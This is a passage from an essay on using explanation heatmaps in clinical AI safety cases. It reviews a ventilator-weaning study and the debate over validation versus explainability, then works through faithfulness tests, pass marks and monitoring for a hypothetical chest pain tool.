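| The model relies on clinically valid factors | Average DeepLIFT scores, literature, clinicians' views | Supported |

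The evidence about training came from influence functions, which estimate how much each training patient improved or worsened a given prediction. The researchers wanted to know whether to include patients whose breathing tube had to go back in within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator. Of the 15 training patients who did most to worsen the prediction, three had needed their tube back, and the researchers excluded all such patients. Excluding them seems sensible, because a tube removed too early is a bad example to learn from, but three out of 15 is weak evidence. It would be no more than chance if such patients made up a fifth of the training data.

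DeepLIFT supplied the evidence that the model relies on valid factors. Averaged over the dataset, its scores were highest for the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, and close to zero for age, sex and ethnicity. Jia and colleagues compared this ranking with a published checklist and consulted clinicians, which tests plausibility. The diagram supports faithfulness only with a claim that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice of method, based on two of its general properties. A deletion test on this network would have been stronger evidence.

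Two details make the ranking less reassuring. First, staff choose the ventilator mode, and if they switch to one that allows spontaneous breathing when they already plan to remove the tube, the model is partly predicting their plan. Second, the reference input sets every feature to its lowest value. If the developers coded sex as 0 or 1, every patient coded 0 would match the reference on sex and get a score of zero for it, whatever the network had learned. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use sex.

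Jia and colleagues tested robustness on the record of a 78-year-old woman whom the model would keep on the ventilator. They used software to find three altered versions of the record that would reverse the prediction. Two changed five features and one changed nine. They took five as the minimum and as a sign of robustness for this patient, but three examples can't rule out a smaller change. All three lowered one pressure setting from 10 to 5, changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial. One also raised her breathing rate and lowered her blood oxygen, which would normally suggest a sicker patient. Those two changes may not have been needed, and the researchers could have checked by running the model again with only the three shared changes.

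Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient. They add that their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, which would often require clinical trials. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), a more recent and less cautious proposal, adds explanations to the NHS safety documents at five stages, from the first list of hazards to monitoring after release. At one stage, SHAP or LIME scores serve as evidence that the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations. Unless someone has first tested those scores against the model, the safety case would present a plausible explanation as proof of how the model reasons. The proposal's worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so there is no evidence yet that the approach finds real faults.

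### Validation, explanations or a simpler model

Some researchers doubt that explanations of single cases belong in the argument. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They think the evidence that a tool is safe should come from validation, which measures how well it performs on the patients it is meant for. But Ghassemi sees explanations as useful for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

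*Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring explanations for models that people cannot inspect directly. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that developers should validate every tool thoroughly but don't have to choose between validating it and explaining it. In their summary, Ghassemi and colleagues object that users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this objection applies mostly to images. A highlighted kidney doesn't show that the model recognised a kidney, because single pixels have no meaning. In health records, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that body mass index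 and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. They also argue that explanations can save effort, since a developer can discard a clinically implausible model before testing it in a trial.

Their point about health records only partly holds for a symptom heatmap. Naming the symptom makes clear what the colour refers to, but the model may still not have used that symptom. The point about discarding models early is stronger, because a developer can investigate an odd explanation before any patient is affected. Such an audit can also partly fill a gap in validation, since an accuracy figure applies only to the hospitals and period tested, and a shortcut that works there may fail elsewhere.

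Both sides therefore accept validation and see a use for explanations in audits. They differ mainly on whether a doctor should see an explanation of the case in front of her. The experiments with clinicians so far support Ghassemi and colleagues on this point.

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by choosing a model whose scores are exact. Jia and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that explanations added afterwards "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. This goes too far for single scores, since a leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one symptom even though it doesn't reproduce the model. But choosing a model with exact scores is still sound advice, and Cinà and colleagues also recommend a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

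The ventilator study shows that a simpler model can perform worse. The network had an AUC of 0.923, and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.827. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the network got about 8% of such pairs wrong and logistic regression about 17%. The comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because a random forest did worse than a single decision tree, which is unusual and suggests that the alternatives could have been better tuned.

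On symptom data, neural networks may be no more accurate than simpler models. In Ahmed's experiment, logistic regression was more accurate than the large language model. A developer who wants to argue that a neural network's heatmap is safe should therefore first show that a model with exact importance scores would be clearly less accurate. If the developer can't show that, the simpler model is the better choice, and most faithfulness tests are unnecessary.

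### Three uses and what each has to prove

The burden of proof is lowest when developers use heatmaps to look for faults. If a heatmap for pneumonia marks the clinic code in red, the developer can change the code, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. A false alarm wastes a little time and harms no patient. The method only has to find faults more efficiently than reading records at random. However, a developer who has looked at 500 heatmaps and found nothing odd can't present this as evidence that the model has no shortcuts, because heatmaps often fail to reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

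A doctor who sees the colours as background information usually can't rerun the model to check them. The developer therefore has to show in advance that the colours match the model as closely as the legend implies, that doctors understand the legend, and that the display doesn't make their decisions worse. The legend matters because people trust explanations too much when designers present them as more rigorous than they are, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn in *Artificial intelligence explainability*.

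The developer needs the strongest evidence when the safety case relies on doctors using the heatmap to catch wrong recommendations. Tests on the model can't show that this works, so the developer needs evidence that clinicians catch more errors with the heatmap. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends that trials with and without explanations measure error detection, appropriate acceptance and rejection of advice, time and workload.

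Such a trial can be very large. If doctors accept 40% of wrong suggestions without a heatmap and 30% with one, a trial needs about 350 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the heatmap lowers acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, the size of the uncertain benefit in Jabbour and colleagues' trial with biased models, the trial needs about 7,000 per group. If the heatmap is presented as background information, a trial needs about 1,500 wrong suggestions per group to rule out a rise of more than five percentage points in accepted errors, assuming the heatmap has no real effect. The true numbers are higher, because these figures treat every decision as independent and decisions by the same doctor are not.

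A developer who can't run a trial that large can drop the safeguard claim and control wrong suggestions in other ways. Jia and colleagues give the example of an online triage system in which certain words trigger an emergency response. A chest pain tool could similarly require the doctor to consider a lung clot whenever the pain gets worse on breathing in, regardless of the model's output.

### A plan for a chest pain tool

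Suppose a developer sells a general-practice tool for patients with non-emergency chest pain. Patients answer 40 questions, and a neural network ranks 12 possible causes. Clinicians have sorted the questions into 15 groups, each about one complaint. The software computes Shapley values for each group as a whole, so questions in the same group, such as "pain on stairs" and "pain on exertion", share a colour on the heatmap.

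The safety case begins with the intended use. The tool is for adult patients, and the doctor writes down her own diagnosis before she opens it. The heatmap is background information. It is not meant for use in emergency departments or for choosing treatment, and the developer doesn't claim that it helps doctors catch errors.

The next step is to identify the hazards. One is that a false reason reassures the doctor. For example, the network might suggest angina mainly because of the patient's age, while the heatmap marks pain on exertion. The doctor sees a textbook reason for angina and stops looking for a clot.

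Another hazard is that the heatmap leaves a decisive symptom uncoloured. Suppose the network ranks a clot low because leg swelling was recorded as absent, and that answer was a typing error. If the heatmap leaves leg swelling grey, the doctor has no reason to check it. Every denied symptom scores zero against a symptom-free baseline, so the developer should instead use a baseline record in which every answer is "unknown". The network must then have been trained on records with many missing answers.

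The developer turns the hazards into claims and gives each claim a test and a pass mark. The pass marks below are illustrative. A real developer would set them with clinicians, based on how much harm a failure could do, and record them before running any test.

| Claim | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked group drives the suggestion | Remove it, and compare with removing another group at random | The top group has the larger effect in at least 90% of cases |
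| Grey groups do not decide the suggestion | Remove all the grey groups together | The suggestion changes in under 5% of cases |
| The colours depend on what the network learned | Scramble the network's weights and rank the groups again | The average rank correlation is below 0.2 |
| The heatmap reveals a shortcut the network uses | Train a copy of the network to rely on a planted clinic code | The code ranks first in at least 90% of the cases it decides |
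| Doctors understand the legend | Ask doctors new to the tool what red means | At least 90% answer that it describes the tool's reasoning, not the patient's disease |
| The heatmap does not make doctors accept more wrong suggestions | Show the same suggestions with and without it, assigned at random | The trial rules out a rise of more than five percentage points |

The test removes the grey groups together because two of them might be interchangeable, like symptoms A and B. It also has to include symptoms the patient denied. With 300 cases, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of change is below 5% only if the suggestion changes in seven cases or fewer.

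The developer should use only cases that are new to the network, and should test right and wrong suggestions separately. Wrong suggestions may be rare in an ordinary sample, but a false reason does the most harm when the suggestion is wrong.

### One pass mark worked through

The claim is that, in at least 90% of cases, removing the top-ranked group of answers weakens support for the suggested diagnosis more than removing another group at random. For each case, the software marks the answers in the top-ranked group as unknown and records how far the log-odds of the suggested diagnosis fall. It then restores those answers and does the same with one other group, chosen at random. The case is a success if the top-ranked group caused the larger fall.

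A heatmap with random colours would succeed about half the time, so 90% is well above chance, but a heatmap can reach it while often missing the most influential group. Suppose five groups matter in each case. If the heatmap ranks the second most influential group first, that group still has a larger effect than three of the other four, so the case has a 75% chance of success. A heatmap that ranked the most influential group first in only 60% of cases, and the second most influential first in the rest, would therefore reach 90%. Larger groups also tend to have larger effects, so the developer should check that the result doesn't depend on group size.

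A sample can do better than the tool's true rate by luck. The developer therefore compares the pass mark with the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion:

lower bound = ( p + z²/2n − z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of successes, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With 300 cases, the results are:

| Successes | Share | Lower bound | Result |
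|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 95.0% | 91.9% | Pass |
| 281 | 93.7% | 90.3% | Pass |
| 280 | 93.3% | 89.9% | Fail |
| 275 | 91.7% | 88.0% | Fail |

With 275 successes, the sample's success rate is above 90%, but that doesn't establish that the true rate is. The rule can also fail a tool whose true rate is above 90%. A tool with a true rate of 95% would pass about 88% of the time, but one with a true rate of 92% would fail about five times in six. A developer who expects a rate close to the pass mark needs more than 300 cases.

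Each subgroup needs a large enough sample of its own. If only 40 of the 300 patients are over 80, 39 successes among them would give a lower bound of 87%, so the heatmap would need a perfect score to pass. The developer could recruit more patients from the groups most likely to have unusual chest pain, or state in the intended use that the heatmap is untested in them. A high overall result can't replace subgroup testing, because a heatmap that succeeded in 98% of the 260 younger patients and only 75% of the 40 older ones would still succeed in 285 of the 300.

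The safety case should list every version of the tool tested, including those that failed, because testing more versions makes it more likely that one passes by chance. A tool with a true rate of exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing. If the developer tries ten such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes rises to about one in six. If a developer adjusts the heatmap after a failure, the next test needs new cases, because the adjustments may fit only the old ones.

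### Recording the assumptions

Another person can repeat these tests only if the developer states how the software produced the colours. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose. For the chest pain tool, with example entries, it might read:

| Item | Entry for the chest pain tool |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Neural network, with its version and training data; log-odds of the selected diagnosis |
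| Features and display | 40 answers in 15 groups; signed scores; fixed colour scale; cut-off for grey |
| Baseline | A record with every answer unknown |
| Meaning of "absent" | The group's answers change to unknown |
| Calculation | Every combination of the 15 groups, 32,768 in total |
| Mathematical properties | Scores add up to the difference from the blank record; they do not give the effect of removing one group |
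| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Result of scrambling the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | 285 successes in 300; change in scores after small changes to the answers |
| Known weaknesses | Related complaints in different groups; unusual records with many blanks |

In a worked example about credit risk, Sarpong and Commey report that two inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated at 0.71, and warn that the scores understate their joint effect. A similar entry for the chest pain tool could record that breathlessness and leg swelling often occur together. The hospital's safety officer needs this detail, but it doesn't have to appear on the doctor's screen.

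The checklist also helps when two attribution methods give different heatmaps, which a hospital may discover if it runs its own check. Sarpong and Commey advise first confirming that both methods explain the same output with the same groups, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing answers, and then measuring sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as real disagreement.

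Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it has no passing scores. A developer could honestly complete all ten items for a heatmap that does no better than chance. The checklist therefore belongs in the safety case as a description of the method, alongside the test results and their passing scores.

### Wording, monitoring and updates

The wording on the screen should not go beyond what the tests support. For this tool, the legend could read: "Red answers raised this tool's score for angina. They do not prove that the patient has angina, and a wrong suggestion can look just as convincing." A label such as "Key symptoms of angina" would be unsupported because it describes the disease, and none of the tests examined the disease.

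A legend is only a warning, so the developer should also build a check into the software. Before displaying the colours, the software removes the top-ranked group and runs the network again. If the score for the diagnosis doesn't fall, it shows "no reliable explanation available" instead of a heatmap. The check takes one extra run per diagnosis and would catch the most obvious kind of false reason, though not every one.

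After release, the hospital or the developer can repeat the deletion test on 100 cases a month. Ten or more failures in a month would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. That would happen in only about 3% of months if the true success rate were still 95%, but in about 94% of months if the rate had fallen to 85%.

Gigiu also recommends tracking whether the explanations drift over time. If neither the network nor the attribution method has changed, a shift in the average colours must come from the patients or from the way staff record their answers. For example, leg swelling might fade from the heatmaps because a new form leaves it out. The network would then receive less information than it did during validation, so the hospital should check its accuracy as well as its heatmaps.

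Jia and colleagues advise regenerating the explanations whenever the model changes. In this plan, the developer should repeat the first four tests in the table of claims on new cases after each update to the network. The developer should also run the old and new versions on the same patients and count how often the diagnosis stays the same but the top-ranked group changes. If that number is large, doctors who have learned what the tool usually highlights should be told.

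The test of the legend doesn't need repeating if the display hasn't changed. The trial with doctors is slow and expensive to repeat. A workable rule, agreed before release, would be to repeat it when the display changes or when the new version makes noticeably different kinds of mistakes. If an update fails the tests on the model, the hospital can switch off the heatmap and keep the ranked list of diagnoses, provided the safety case never relied on the heatmap as a safeguard.
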